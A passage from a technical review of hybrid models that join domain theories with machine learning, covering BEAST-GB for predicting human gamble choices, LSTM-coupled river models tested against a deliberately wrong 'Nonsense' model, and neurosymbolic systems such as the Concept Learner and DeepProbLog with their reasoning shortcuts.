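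The comparison isn't completely even. The classical theories were fitted only to the 182 problems, while BEAST's parameters came from data that also included choices after feedback and problems with unknown probabilities. BEAST was also designed for problems of this general kind.

### Thousands of choice problems

*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of this work, adds two larger data sets. One is Choices13k, which has 9,831 usable problems and participants recruited online. BEAST-GB predicted these participants' choices better than neural networks trained on far more data.

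In a 2024 version of the preprint, Plonsky and colleagues report that BEAST-GB trained on 176 problems did better than a neural network trained on about 9,000, roughly 50 times as many. With all the training data, BEAST-GB reached 96.2% "completeness", a measure that is 0% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect model of the population, whose only error comes from the limited number of people sampled.

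The 50-fold figure doesn't isolate the data saved by using BEAST, because the two models also differ in other ways. BEAST-GB uses boosted trees, which often work better than neural networks on small tables of data. The network's results were copied from a 2021 paper. BEAST's parameters had also already been fitted to people's choices on 90 problems from the 2015 contest, and Choices13k used the same procedure to generate its problems. Adding those 90 problems to the 176 still leaves a very large difference.

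Removing features from the same trees gives a cleaner comparison. With all the training data, removing BEAST's prediction made no significant difference. Removing the psychological features raised the squared error to 0.00877, significantly worse than the full model, and removing both raised it to 0.00915. Only about 16 people faced each problem, so these totals include a lot of sampling noise, and the proportional differences in avoidable error are larger than those in total error.

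These results fit the explanation suggested for the contest. With thousands of problems, the trees could learn how to combine the mechanisms, so they no longer needed BEAST's combination. They still did better when given the mechanisms as features than when they had to learn them from the data.

### When BEAST itself predicts badly

The second large data set, HAB22, combines 1,565 problems from 15 experiments. The gambles have at most two outcomes, and participants got no feedback. With its original parameters, BEAST reached only 36% completeness, while the best of 53 other behavioural models, a version of cumulative prospect theory, reached 93.8%. BEAST gives a lot of weight to differences in expected value, but people in many of these experiments paid little attention to them.

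BEAST-GB nevertheless reached 94.8%. BEAST's predictions were badly biased, but they ranked the problems in roughly the right order; their rank correlation with the real choice rates was 0.819. If BEAST predicts that 90% of people will choose an option when only 65% do, the trees can learn to correct 90% to 65%.

The hybrid's lead of one percentage point over prospect theory is less secure. Plonsky and colleagues trained BEAST-GB directly on average choice rates, the quantity the test measured, while the prospect theory predictions were averages from models fitted to individuals. The lead was smaller when the test used the same people as the training data. The reported significance (p = 0.008) is probably overstated, because it comes from a t-test on 50 training runs that reuse much of the same data.

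HAB22 also made it possible to test the hybrid on experiments left out of its training data. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* had drawn attention to systematic differences between experimental settings, which can make a model that predicts well in one fail in another. When Plonsky and colleagues trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the experiments and tested it on the remaining one, its completeness was still high, averaging 85.3%, compared with 94.8% when it had trained on data from every experiment.

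Some problems appeared in more than one experiment, so the team could compare BEAST-GB with simply using the choice rate from one experiment to predict the rate in another. BEAST-GB's squared error was 10% lower. None of the other behavioural models did this. Part of the advantage comes from smoothing, because a choice rate from a few dozen people contains random error that a model trained on many problems can average out.

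### Does BEAST explain the hybrid?

BEAST-GB, which won the contest, uses 38 inputs and hundreds of trees, so nobody can follow its calculation by reading it. Plonsky and colleagues proposed using BEAST's mechanisms to explain its predictions. They argued that this would work in almost every case because the two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.963.

A correlation of 0.963 still allows sizeable differences between the hybrid's predictions and BEAST's. A straight-line function of BEAST's predictions accounts for about 93% of the variation in the hybrid's. Suppose, for illustration, that the hybrid's predicted choice rates vary between problems with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. They would then typically differ from that straight line by about 7 points, almost as much as the hybrid's typical error of 7.5 points. Many choice problems also have an obviously better option,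 which raises the correlation because almost any sensible model will make similar predictions to BEAST's on those problems.

The argument is weakest where the two models disagree. The hybrid can improve on BEAST only by departing from it, and in those cases BEAST's explanation is for a different prediction. A user who trusted the hybrid for its greater accuracy would be relying on the part that BEAST doesn't explain. HAB22 is the extreme case, with BEAST at 36% completeness and the hybrid at 94.8%. Plonsky and colleagues acknowledge that a high correlation is more likely when the theory already predicts well, but then there is less reason to add the trees.

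Even when BEAST and the hybrid make the same prediction, they may do so for different reasons. In the example with the 60-shekel prize, BEAST might predict that most people choose A because they usually imagine B paying nothing. The trees might make the same prediction because B has the lower minimum payoff. Matching the hybrid's prediction is therefore not enough for BEAST's explanation to meet Zhong and colleagues' standard of faithfulness.

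Plonsky and colleagues also calculated SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the input features. In HAB22, BEAST's prediction was the most important feature by this measure, yet removing it made the hybrid only slightly worse. This can happen because the other features contain much of the same information. A high SHAP value therefore shows that the trees used BEAST's prediction, but not that the hybrid's accuracy depended on it. It is also not evidence about whether people imagine outcomes the way BEAST describes.

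The test that changes one latent variable at a time is hard to do cleanly here because the features all come from the same two gambles. If only the chance that B pays more than A changes, the features may describe a pair of gambles that can't exist.

Another approach keeps the theory as the final step and uses machine learning to fit it. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* (2024) does this with AS-BEAST, a trainable version of BEAST. On the largest public data set of risky choice, AS-BEAST predicted about as well as deep neural networks and better than the original BEAST. Its predictions also come with an explanation in BEAST's terms.

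That transparency seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. Plonsky and colleagues report that a retrained variation of BEAST reached 88.3% completeness on Choices13k, about the same as the best neural network from 2021 but below BEAST-GB's 96.2%.

Researchers can also search for a readable formula. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports that an automated search on Choices13k found a version of prospect theory that predicted preferences with 82.4% accuracy. A neural network version of the theory, which could learn any shape for the value and probability curves, reached 82.33%. In this case a short formula did as well as the network, although the network was also confined to prospect theory.

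### Choices that the theory did not help to predict

In CPC18's second track, entrants predicted the choices of particular people in problems where the training data already showed how at least 90 others had chosen. None of the 12 entries, several of which used BEAST, beat a baseline that predicted each person would behave like the average of the others. When many people have already faced a problem, their choices seem to contain most of the information BEAST could have added. Neither those choices nor BEAST's parameters, which describe a population, show how a particular person differs from the rest.

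The evidence is mixed for games, where the outcome depends on what other players do. Plonsky and colleagues note that purely data-driven methods had already predicted behaviour well in some economic games, though they did badly with gambles. When the team applied its own method to two data sets from games in which players move in turn, the hybrid beat the behavioural model alone on both.

The theory failed more clearly on gambles described in words. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), people chose between options described by their character, such as one that is consistent but never pays a surprisingly large amount. The researchers tried using BEAST in several ways, including pretraining models on 20,000 numerical choices labelled by BEAST and using a language model to extract BEAST-like features from the text. Models without behavioural theory still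 predicted people's choices better.

The likely reason is that BEAST needs payoffs and probabilities, which these descriptions don't contain. A language model has to estimate them before the theory can be applied, and its errors then pass into every feature. The theory may therefore be of little use here even if it describes how people choose between numerical gambles quite well.

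## Replacing the domain model with a wrong one: experiments on rivers

If the domain model in a hybrid contributes knowledge, replacing it with a deliberately wrong one should make the predictions worse. Plonsky and colleagues removed BEAST's prediction from their hybrid, which removed both an input and the knowledge in it. Substituting a wrong model keeps the design the same and changes mainly the knowledge. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues ran this test on British rivers with the parameter-coupled models described in the first section, in which an LSTM resets the domain model's parameters each day.

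### Three water models and one network

They trained on records from 1980 to 1997 and tested on 1998 to 2008, in 669 catchments. The network had the same architecture throughout, but it controlled one of three domain models:

- The standard model has a snow store, a soil store and three further stores that drain at different speeds. It has eight parameters.
- The single store is the two-parameter river model from the first section.
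- The "Nonsense" model sends rain first into the groundwater store, then into an intermediate store, and only then into the soil, which feeds the river. It has no store for fast runoff.

The accuracy score, on which 1 is perfect as before, is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the measured flow)

A score of 0.87 means that the squared error is 13% of the variance. The table gives the median over all catchments.

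| Domain model | Alone, constant parameters | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single store | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Nonsense | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None (pure learner) | – | 0.87 |

The Nonsense model scored 0.25 below the standard model when each ran alone, but only 0.04 below when each was joined to the network. The Nonsense hybrid also beat the standard model without a network in 60% of catchments. The remaining gap might have been smaller if the allowed parameter ranges had let the misplaced stores drain faster, since the network pushed those stores' parameters to their lower limits.

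The wide range allowed for k helps explain the single store's result. With 100 mm in the store, the network can produce any flow from 0.2 to 100 mm a day. The water still has to balance over time, but the network can also scale evaporation, even down to zero, so the equation rules out very little.

In the paper's open peer review, a referee suggested an even simpler domain model, flow = c × rain, with the network setting c each day. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues replied that this model would very likely score about as well as the LSTM but would not be interpretable. The claim about the score seems wrong for daily data, because the formula gives no flow on a dry day, whatever c is. A single store carries water over from wet days to dry ones.

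Conserving water also hurt performance in some catchments. The standard hybrid scored below zero in 44 catchments, and the pure learner in 3. Of those 44, 37 were also among the worst for the standard model alone, which suggests faulty input data. If the rain gauges recorded too little rain, a pure learner can compensate, but a model that conserves water can't. In 60 near-natural catchments large enough for daily data, the standard hybrid scored 0.87, the pure learner 0.88 and the Nonsense hybrid 0.82.

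### Soil moisture from a wrong model

None of the models was trained on soil moisture data, so a comparison with outside data could show whether the soil store tracks actual soil moisture. The median correlation with the ERA5-Land reconstruction was 0.86 for the standard hybrid, 0.85 for the Nonsense model and 0.82 for the single-store model, so the standard hybrid's high correlation is not good evidence for its structure.

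All three models receive the same rain and evaporation data, and soil moisture depends strongly on both. Almost any store that fills with rain and loses water to evaporation will be fuller in winter than in summer. The referee called correlation a very weak measure for such cyclic data. Even for the timing of changes, a high correlation is weak evidence unless it is clearly higher than the correlation from a wrong model or a plain seasonal average.

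When the standard model ran without the network, its soil moisture also correlated at 0.86 with ERA5-Land, and at 0.96 with the hybrid's soil moisture. This store therefore worked much the same with the network as without it, though we can't tell from this agreement whether it worked correctly in either case.

A pure learner can also estimate soil moisture with a probe, a small second model, often a linear formula, that estimates a named quantity from the network's internal values. In 2022, Lees and colleagues trained one on an LSTM for the same British data, and its median correlation with ERA5-Land was 0.90. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it learned from soil moisture data and the hybrid did not. But a linear probe needs few examples, so the hybrid has a clear advantage only for quantities with almost no data.

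Probes work on river networks partly because an LSTM's memory resembles a set of stores, as De la Fuente, Ehsani and colleagues (2024), in *Toward interpretable LSTM-based modeling of hydrological systems*, explain. With k at 20 days, the single store follows the first rule below, and a memory cell in an LSTM follows the second:

storage today = 0.95 × storage yesterday + net rain

cell today = f × cell yesterday + i × new information

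The network recalculates f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, at each step. A cell with f near 0.95 drains much like the store, although it is not required to conserve water and may mix several kinds of information. De la Fuente and colleagues redesigned the LSTM around this similarity. In a test on ten catchments, their version needed fewer cells for similar accuracy. In 588 American catchments, its weights on past weather distinguished rivers fed by snowmelt from those fed by recent or older rain. The redesign makes a river model somewhat more transparent without adding a domain model.

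Acuña Espinoza and colleagues argue that adding stores to the domain model should leave the network less to correct, but that a large set of stores with changing parameters is close to an LSTM.

### Measuring how much the network compensates

Accuracy hardly distinguished the good domain model from the bad one, so the follow-up study *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) looked inside the network. It started from the idea that a perfect domain model needs only constant parameters. Large day-to-day changes in the parameters would therefore suggest that the network is compensating for something.

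They first checked this on synthetic rivers. They took real rain and evaporation data from five British catchments and generated the flow with a known equation:

flow = S^1.2 / 24

They also scaled evaporation by 0.8. When the hybrid contained this equation, the network kept its parameters almost constant and recovered all three numbers. When the hybrid had only a linear store, with flow = S/k, the network raised k at low flow and lowered it at high flow, because the linear store matches the true flow only if k = 24 × S^(−0.2). This makes k about 15 days with 10 mm in the store and just under 10 days with 100 mm. Both hybrids predicted the flow almost perfectly.

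One hybrid had an unnecessary parameter, the minimum storage needed for any flow to occur. The network set it to zero, which made the equations identical to the true ones.

To measure compensation with one number, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues used entropy, which is high when values are widely spread and low when they are concentrated:

H = −∫ p(h) log p(h) dh

Here h is the set of values under study, and p is their density over the test period. Entropy is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and can be negative for continuous values like these.

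They first tried the entropy of the parameters, but this depends on the number of parameters. An extra parameter that stays within a range of width 0.01 lowers the total entropy by about 4.6 nats, so the hybrid with the unnecessary parameter ranked above the true one. They therefore switched to the network's hidden states, the internal values from which it calculates its output. Every network in the synthetic test had ten hidden states.

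This gave a sensible ranking. The hybrid with the true equation had the lowest entropy. The five hybrids whose equations could match or come close to the true ones had lower entropy than the pure learner, and the three whose equations could not had higher entropy. The pure learner could therefore serve as a dividing line between helpful and misleading domain models.

### How the network bypasses a store

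Nobody knows the true equations for real rivers, so the pure learner was the only reference. It had the lowest entropy in 91% of 671 British catchments. By this measure, none of the three domain models made the task easier in those catchments. The standard hybrid had the lowest entropy in only eight catchments.

The Nonsense hybrid had lower median entropy than the standard one, and one catchment suggests how this can happen. In the Nonsense model, the amount of water leaving the soil store is

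outflow = inflow × (storage / capacity)^β

The network varied the capacity to keep it close to the storage. This kept the fraction in brackets close to 1, so water left the soil almost as soon as it arrived. The network also kept the level of the groundwater store nearly constant. As a result, the chain of three stores behaved roughly like a single store with a delay, which is a reasonable description of a river.

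The standard model did no better in this catchment, although it predicted the flow well with constant parameters. The network stopped using the model's groundwater store and sent most of the water through the fast one. The hybrid's predicted flow looked much like that of the standard model alone, so a user who read off the groundwater level would have had no reason to suspect that the hybrid had stopped using that store.

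Álvarez Chaves and colleagues accept that low entropy does not prove that a domain model is right, since the model may only be easy to reshape. One of their own tests also shows that entropy depends on how much freedom the network has as well as on how good the domain model is. When they let only β change daily in the standard model and kept the other seven parameters constant, entropy went up, though the equations were the same.

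Entropy also depends on scale. Halving the values of all 64 hidden states lowers the entropy by 44 nats but loses no information, because the network can compensate by doubling the weights applied to them. The median entropy was −151 nats for the pure learner and −113 for the standard hybrid. If the pure learner's hidden states were 45% smaller, that would account for the whole gap. The synthetic test makes this less worrying, since entropy ranked the models correctly there, but all the models in that test predicted equally well, unlike those on the real rivers.

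The plots of parameters and stores are better evidence than the entropy values because they show directly what the network did, but they cover few catchments. Both studies also used the same British data and the same three domain models, and Álvarez Chaves and colleagues say their findings may not hold elsewhere.

### Nonsense as an input

The same study also tested feature coupling, in which each domain model first ran with constant parameters and an LSTM then received the weather along with the domain model's predicted flow and the contents of its stores. These hybrids came close to the pure learner's accuracy but did not exceed it. Adding the standard model's output barely changed the network's entropy, while adding the Nonsense model's output lowered it in close to 80% of catchments.

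The likely reason is that three stores in a row produce a delayed and smoothed version of the rain, which is a useful input to the network even if the stores' labels are wrong. The equivalent test for BEAST would be to give the decision trees the output of a deliberately wrong theory of choice.

### The case for river hybrids

The British studies were partly a response to a successful American one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with multiphysical outputs*, combined a network with HBV, a widely used model similar to the British standard model. They tested the hybrid on 671 American catchments and compared its evaporation estimates with ones based on satellite data.

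| Model | Median NSE | Correlation for evaporation |
|---|---|---|
| Original HBV, constant parameters from the network | 0.628 | 0.788 |
| Revised HBV, constant parameters from the network | 0.694 | 0.787 |
| Revised HBV, two parameters changing daily | 0.715 | 0.848 |
| Pure learner | 0.72 | – |

The hybrid achieved most of its improvement over the original HBV with constant parameters. Feng and colleagues warned against letting too many parameters vary from day to day, because the hybrid might then "revert to being an LSTM variant". The single-store experiment later confirmed that risk. Feng and colleagues' model let only some parameters vary, so the British results, where every parameter could vary, don't directly apply to it.

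The evaporation figures also suggest that flexibility can improve a latent variable. The correlation rose to 0.833 when only the evaporation parameter changed daily, but barely changed when only the runoff parameter did. Feng and colleagues think the network was correcting a crude evaporation formula or representing seasonal changes in vegetation. That is plausible, but the satellite product is itself a modelled estimate, and a wrong-model control would make the case much stronger.

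It is less clear that HBV's equations account for the accuracy. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) points out that the revised model is sixteen copies of HBV run side by side and averaged. It cites a comparison in which sixteen copies with constant parameters scored 0.71 and a single copy scored 0.63. Much of the gain may therefore come from averaging many simple models. Averaging also makes it harder to say what any one store represents.

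The strongest remaining argument for these hybrids is that they produce quantities a pure learner does not. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues still counted this as an advantage, despite their criticism. One benefit is that the model is easier to check. *HydroTuring* (2026), a set of 37 physical tests for river models, could not score an LSTM on 26 of them, in 24 cases because the network gives no figures for evaporation, storage or heat. If a hybrid does give these figures, tests can detect errors in them.

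But a hybrid model can produce a number for a quantity without evidence for it. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) describes a hybrid model of the water and carbon cycles that divides evaporation into water from plants, soil and wet leaves. The training data contain only the total, and different divisions fit it equally well, so the data can't determine how much came from plants.

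### Floods larger than any in training

Equations might also help predict extreme floods, since a network has few examples to learn from. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, tested this with Feng and colleagues' hybrid in 531 American catchments. They trained only on years without a five-year flood (a flow that a river's yearly peak exceeds about once in five years) and tested on the years that had one.

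Over the whole test period, the pure learner had a median score of 0.75, the hybrid 0.71 and HBV alone 0.64. The pure learner was slightly better at flood peaks up to the 25-year level. For rarer floods, the differences between the hybrid and the pure learner were smaller than those between training runs with different random starts. On the largest floods, typical errors were near 60% for all three models.

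Unlike the hybrid, the pure learner can't predict flows above a certain limit, because it calculates flow as a weighted sum of hidden states that stay between −1 and 1. In this experiment the limit was 83.9 mm a day, and some floods were larger. The hybrid did better in a group of catchments in the Pacific Northwest, where the largest floods often exceeded the limit. Leaving large floods out of the training data made the limit lower than it would be in normal use, but there would still be one.

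HBV's stores have no such limit, yet the hybrid also predicted too little water in the largest floods. HBV passes all rain through stores that drain gradually, which flattens a sudden peak. The network could have countered this with the runoff parameter, but it reached the end of its allowed range. In two of the four floods that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues examined closely, the river also carried more water than the recorded rain supplied. Either the rain data were wrong or the model had missed melting snow. In dry regions, where heavy rain can run straight off the surface, the pure learner was usually better.

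### Rivers without flow records

Feng and colleagues expected hybrids to lose less accuracy than an LSTM in catchments that were not in the training data. Xia tested this on three continents, using his own version of their hybrid. He also built a new domain model with 35 parameters per catchment and refined it with the help of AI agents. A network sets these parameters from features of the catchment such as soil and climate, and they don't change from day to day. The table gives median scores for catchments used in training and for catchments held out entirely.

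| Catchments | Feng-type hybrid | Pure learner (LSTM) | Xia's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, in training | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.863 |
| Britain, held out | 0.739 | 0.723 | 0.755 |
| United States, in training | 0.713 | 0.751 | 0.765 |
| United States, held out | 0.677 | 0.719 | 0.674 |
| Australia, in training | 0.748 | 0.762 | 0.778 |
| Australia, held out | 0.677 | 0.692 | 0.614 |

Only the British figures fit the prediction. There, the hybrid's median fell by 0.09 and the pure learner's by 0.15. In the other two countries, the two medians fell by about the same amount. Even in Britain, the two models did not differ reliably when compared catchment by catchment in the held-out group, which had only 64 catchments.

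Xia's model is the best evidence here that the choice of equations can matter. In the catchments used for training, it came close to the LSTM or beat it, although an average of three LSTMs did slightly better. HBV, with its parameters set in the same way, scored 0.825 in Britain and 0.690 in the United States. When Xia removed the evaporation refinements from his model and retrained it, the score for the typical American catchment fell by 0.015. A worse domain model gives worse predictions when the parameters are constant, because the network can't compensate for a bad structure by adjusting them every day.

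The same rigidity probably hurt the model in held-out catchments. The network produces a single set of parameters for a catchment even when the catchment's features aren't enough to predict how it behaves. Xia ran the model 32 times with slightly altered features and averaged the results. With larger alterations, this raised the held-out score in Australia from 0.614 to 0.708, about the same as the LSTM's, but lowered the score in the catchments used for training from 0.778 to 0.760.

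The models were trained on flow records from hundreds of rivers, but none from these held-out ones. The comparison therefore measures how well what they learned transfers to new rivers, not data efficiency. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues say it is an open question how well river hybrids work with small data sets.

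## Tests of systems that combine neural networks with logic or named concepts

Most systems that combine neural networks with logic put the explicit part last, unlike BEAST-GB. A network turns an image or text into named concepts, such as "red light" or "the digit 3", and explicit rules derive the answer from them. Concept bottleneck models are similar but use a simple learned predictor instead of rules.

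When a neural network recognises the concepts and rules then determine the answer, the network has to learn only the recognition. The saving in data should therefore be largest when the reasoning is complicated and the recognition is easy. A person can read in the rules how the answer depends on the concepts, so the main question for transparency is whether the concepts are faithful.

### Answering questions with small programs

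The best-known evidence on data efficiency comes from CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with about ten machine-written questions per image. Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, built a system that answers a question such as "How many red objects are there?" in four steps:

1. A pretrained detector finds the objects, and a second network describes each one with a list of numbers.
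2. A parser translates the question into a short program, here "filter red, then count".
3. A learned colour operator measures how similar each object is to a learned vector for "red". It converts the similarity into a probability, σ((similarity − γ)/τ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and the constants γ and τ set its midpoint and steepness.
4. Fixed code runs the program on these probabilities. If three objects are red with probabilities 0.98, 0.95 and 0.03, the sum is 1.96 and the answer is 2.

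Apart from the detector, the system learns only from images, questions and answers, so nobody has to label the colours. When an answer is wrong, training can trace the error back through the fixed code and adjust the probabilities. It can't trace the error back to the parser, because a program is a discrete choice, so the parser learns by trial and error from whether its programs give correct answers. Training starts with short questions about simple scenes, which Mao and colleagues found essential.

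The table compares the Concept Learner with two neural systems, MAC and TbD. MAC focuses on different parts of the question and image over a series of steps. TbD assembles a network from modules, and its parser learned from 700,000 example programs, so it isn't a pure learner.

| System | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy with 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | 99.2% | 98.9% |
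| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |
| MAC, given the detected objects | 79.5% | 51.2% |
| TbD, given the detected objects | 84.1% | 52.6% |

The Concept Learner was as accurate with a tenth of the training images as MAC was with all of them. By the definition used here, that is a tenfold reduction in data, at least when the data are counted as images with questions.

MAC's accuracy with a tenth of the training data depends heavily on how researchers choose that tenth. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018), which introduced MAC, reports 85.5% accuracy with a tenth of the data, 94.3% with a quarter and 97.6% with half. Its tenth was a random sample of questions, which would include at least one question for about 65% of the images, whereas Mao and colleagues kept a tenth of the images. MAC's accuracy therefore seems to have depended more on the variety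 of images than on the number of questions.

### Counting the rules as an input

The Concept Learner also had knowledge that MAC lacked, in the form of a hand-written language of operations. This language fits CLEVR unusually well because the benchmark's makers generated each question from a similar kind of program. The domain model therefore had almost no misspecification. On ordinary photographs, the Concept Learner was only about as accurate as MAC and a simpler network.

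The detector learned from 4,000 CLEVR scenes with a labelled box around each object, in addition to the 5,000 scenes that the Concept Learner used with questions. MAC and TbD became less accurate when they received the detected objects, even with all the training data. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the design of those networks, so the test doesn't show how much of the reduction in training data came from the detector.

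There is no standard way to convert a page of rules into an equivalent number of examples. But people write the rules only once, so the effort is easier to justify if the same rules serve many cases. After training on short questions and scenes with fewer than six objects, the Concept Learner scored 98.8% on longer questions and larger scenes, compared with 91.9% for TbD. Both systems used parsers trained on the full data set, so the test covered recognition and program execution but not question translation.

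The Concept Learner also classified objects' colours, shapes, sizes and materials with about 99% accuracy. CLEVR makes this easier because its questions name these concepts and use them in many ways, which resembles training on several tasks at once. Accuracy was lower for spatial relations, which are never the direct subject of a question.

### Pretrained models in place of trained ones

A foundation model, a large network pretrained on general data, can often recognise a digit or a shape without further training. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model can replace the trained network in a neurosymbolic system. The researchers kept the hand-written program and prompted a foundation model with two to nine examples per concept type. The table gives the best result of each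 kind.

| Task | Trained network and program | Prompted model and program |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 86.0% |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 96.6% | 71.0% |
| Family relationships in a text | 40.0% | 79.0% |
| Questions about CLEVR scenes | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Plant species from a leaf | 82.3% | 50.9% |

The prompted systems needed far fewer examples of each task because they had already been pretrained on enormous amounts of other data. The systems in both columns use rules, so the table doesn't measure what the rules contribute.

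A better test of the rules is to give the same model each problem with and without the program. Stein and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the family relationships and CLEVR questions. Accuracy stayed high with the program as the problems became more complex, but without it the model did worse on complex problems, even when it reasoned step by step. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision Language Programs* (2026) also found that programs built on a vision-language model's descriptions of images beat direct prompting. Gemini 2.0 Flash dates from early 2025, and a current model might need the program less.

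### A robot and the Tower of Hanoi

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared a neurosymbolic robot with π0, a vision-language-action model (a pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements). The task was a simulated version of the Tower of Hanoi with blocks, in which a player moves a tower one piece at a time and may never put a larger piece on a smaller one.

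In the neurosymbolic system, a planner works out the sequence of moves, and small networks carry them out. These networks learned from 50 demonstrations of moving a single block. The team fine-tuned π0 on 300 longer demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. A second version of π0 received each step of a correct plan as an instruction.

| Task | Neurosymbolic system | π0 | π0 with a correct plan |
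|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the three-block difference probably does not come from planning. The three-block task takes seven moves. If each succeeded independently at the rate in the first row, the neurosymbolic system would finish 0.99⁷ = 93% of games, π0 would finish 0.87⁷ = 38%, and π0 with a plan would finish under 3%. These figures are close to the measured ones. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements rather than moves in the wrong order.

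The planner mattered more with four blocks, which take fifteen moves. By the same calculation, π0 would have a 12% chance of success if it knew the moves, but it never succeeded. It tended to repeat the three-block sequence. The version with a correct plan did too, and often moved the first block to the wrong place despite the instruction.

In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), a logic solver inferred the neurosymbolic system's rules from demonstrations, so nobody had to write them by hand. In the three-disk puzzle, the solver found that a disk can move if nothing lies on it or on its destination and the destination is larger than the disk. But people still had to label the action as a move and show which arrangements each demonstration connected. The system also used a separately trained detector for the blocks' positions.

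The two systems differ in almost everything, and Duggan and colleagues tested each with only one amount of data, so the figures of 50 and 300 demonstrations don't measure how much data the rules saved. They also trained π0 with a default setting meant for a different format of movement data. They found that turning it off did not change the overall pattern, but π0 may still have performed worse than it could have.

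*NS-VLA* (2026) describes a smaller change, which keeps the action network's design and adds a module that divides the instruction into steps and tracks the current one. On a real robot arm, the system succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, compared with 40 for the VLA-Adapter model. Some of the gain may come from an extra round of training on the system's own successful attempts. For longer tasks that involve exploring a scene, *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and explicit action rules outperformed larger models that chose actions directly.

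Rules can also enter through the training data. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) describes a learned planner that plans the whole solution to a four-disk puzzle in a single call. A symbolic planner generated the random legal moves in the learned planner's training data, so the learned planner still benefited from someone's knowledge of the rules.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

DeepProbLog, a widely studied neurosymbolic system, computes the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of every combination of concepts that leads to it:

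P(answer) = Σ P(concepts), over all combinations that give this answer

For example, suppose the task is to compute the XOR of three bits, and the network gives 100 a probability of 0.9 and 110 a probability of 0.1. The XOR of 100 is 1 and the XOR of 110 is 0, so DeepProbLog gives the answer 1 a probability of 0.9. If the true bits are 111, whose XOR is also 1, training will still reward the network for reporting 100.

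Only one of the 65,536 readings that fit this task is correct. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog until they had 30 runs with nearly perfect answers, and all 30 had learned wrong concepts. The network received the bits themselves rather than pictures of them, so errors in image recognition were not the reason. When the team made the network process each bit separately, none of the 30 runs learned wrong concepts. For sums of two handwritten digits, the same change reduced the share of wrong readings from 96.7% to zero.

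Shortcuts are harder to fix in other tasks. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks with known shortcuts. The table gives F1 scores for answers and then for concepts, where 1 is perfect. In the digit task, models train only on certain pairs of even digits and pairs of odd digits. The second task asks whether images of coloured shapes share a pattern, and the third asks which actions are safe in a computer-drawn traffic scene.

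| System | Digit sums | Shape patterns | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Plain network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
| Network using CLIP features | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 |

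Logic Tensor Networks use penalty coupling and allow rules to be partly true. CLIP is a pretrained image model. The last two systems have no named concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues estimated concepts for them by searching each network's internal values, a method that can add noise.

The rules did little to improve the concepts here, as DeepProbLog's concept scores are close to those of a plain network trained without rules. The concept bottleneck model learned better concepts because it received some concept labels, but its simple predictor could not represent the shape pattern, so its answers were poor.

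Bortolotti and colleagues also changed the driving rules so that a vehicle could pass a red light in an emergency. DeepProbLog's score for actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and the plain network's fell from 0.93 to 0.47. The network using CLIP scored highest, at 0.81. Because it had no explicit rules to replace, much of this test probably didn't depend on applying the new rule correctly.

Stein and colleagues found that their trained systems, too, could reach right answers using wrong concepts. Among problems that a trained system answered correctly and prompted Gemini did not, the trained system had identified the right concepts in 0% of cases for family relationships, 14% for CLEVR and 16% for leaves. These percentages exclude problems that both systems solved, so they don't measure the trained systems' overall accuracy.

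The leaf task's rules also depend on information the images don't contain. The program identifies a species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture, but ten people who looked at the photographs could not agree on the textures. A trained network can still get the species right by outputting whichever texture makes the program return that species.

### How well the remedies worked

Marconato and colleagues tested several remedies on a similar digit task, with 16 of the 100 possible pairs in the training data. They tried making the network reconstruct the image from its concepts, encouraging it to use all ten digits equally often, and labelling some of the digits. Every system read the two digits separately. Semantic Loss, the third system in the table, uses a probabilistic penalty for breaking the rules. Each cell gives the F1 scores for sums and then digits, in per cent.

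| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
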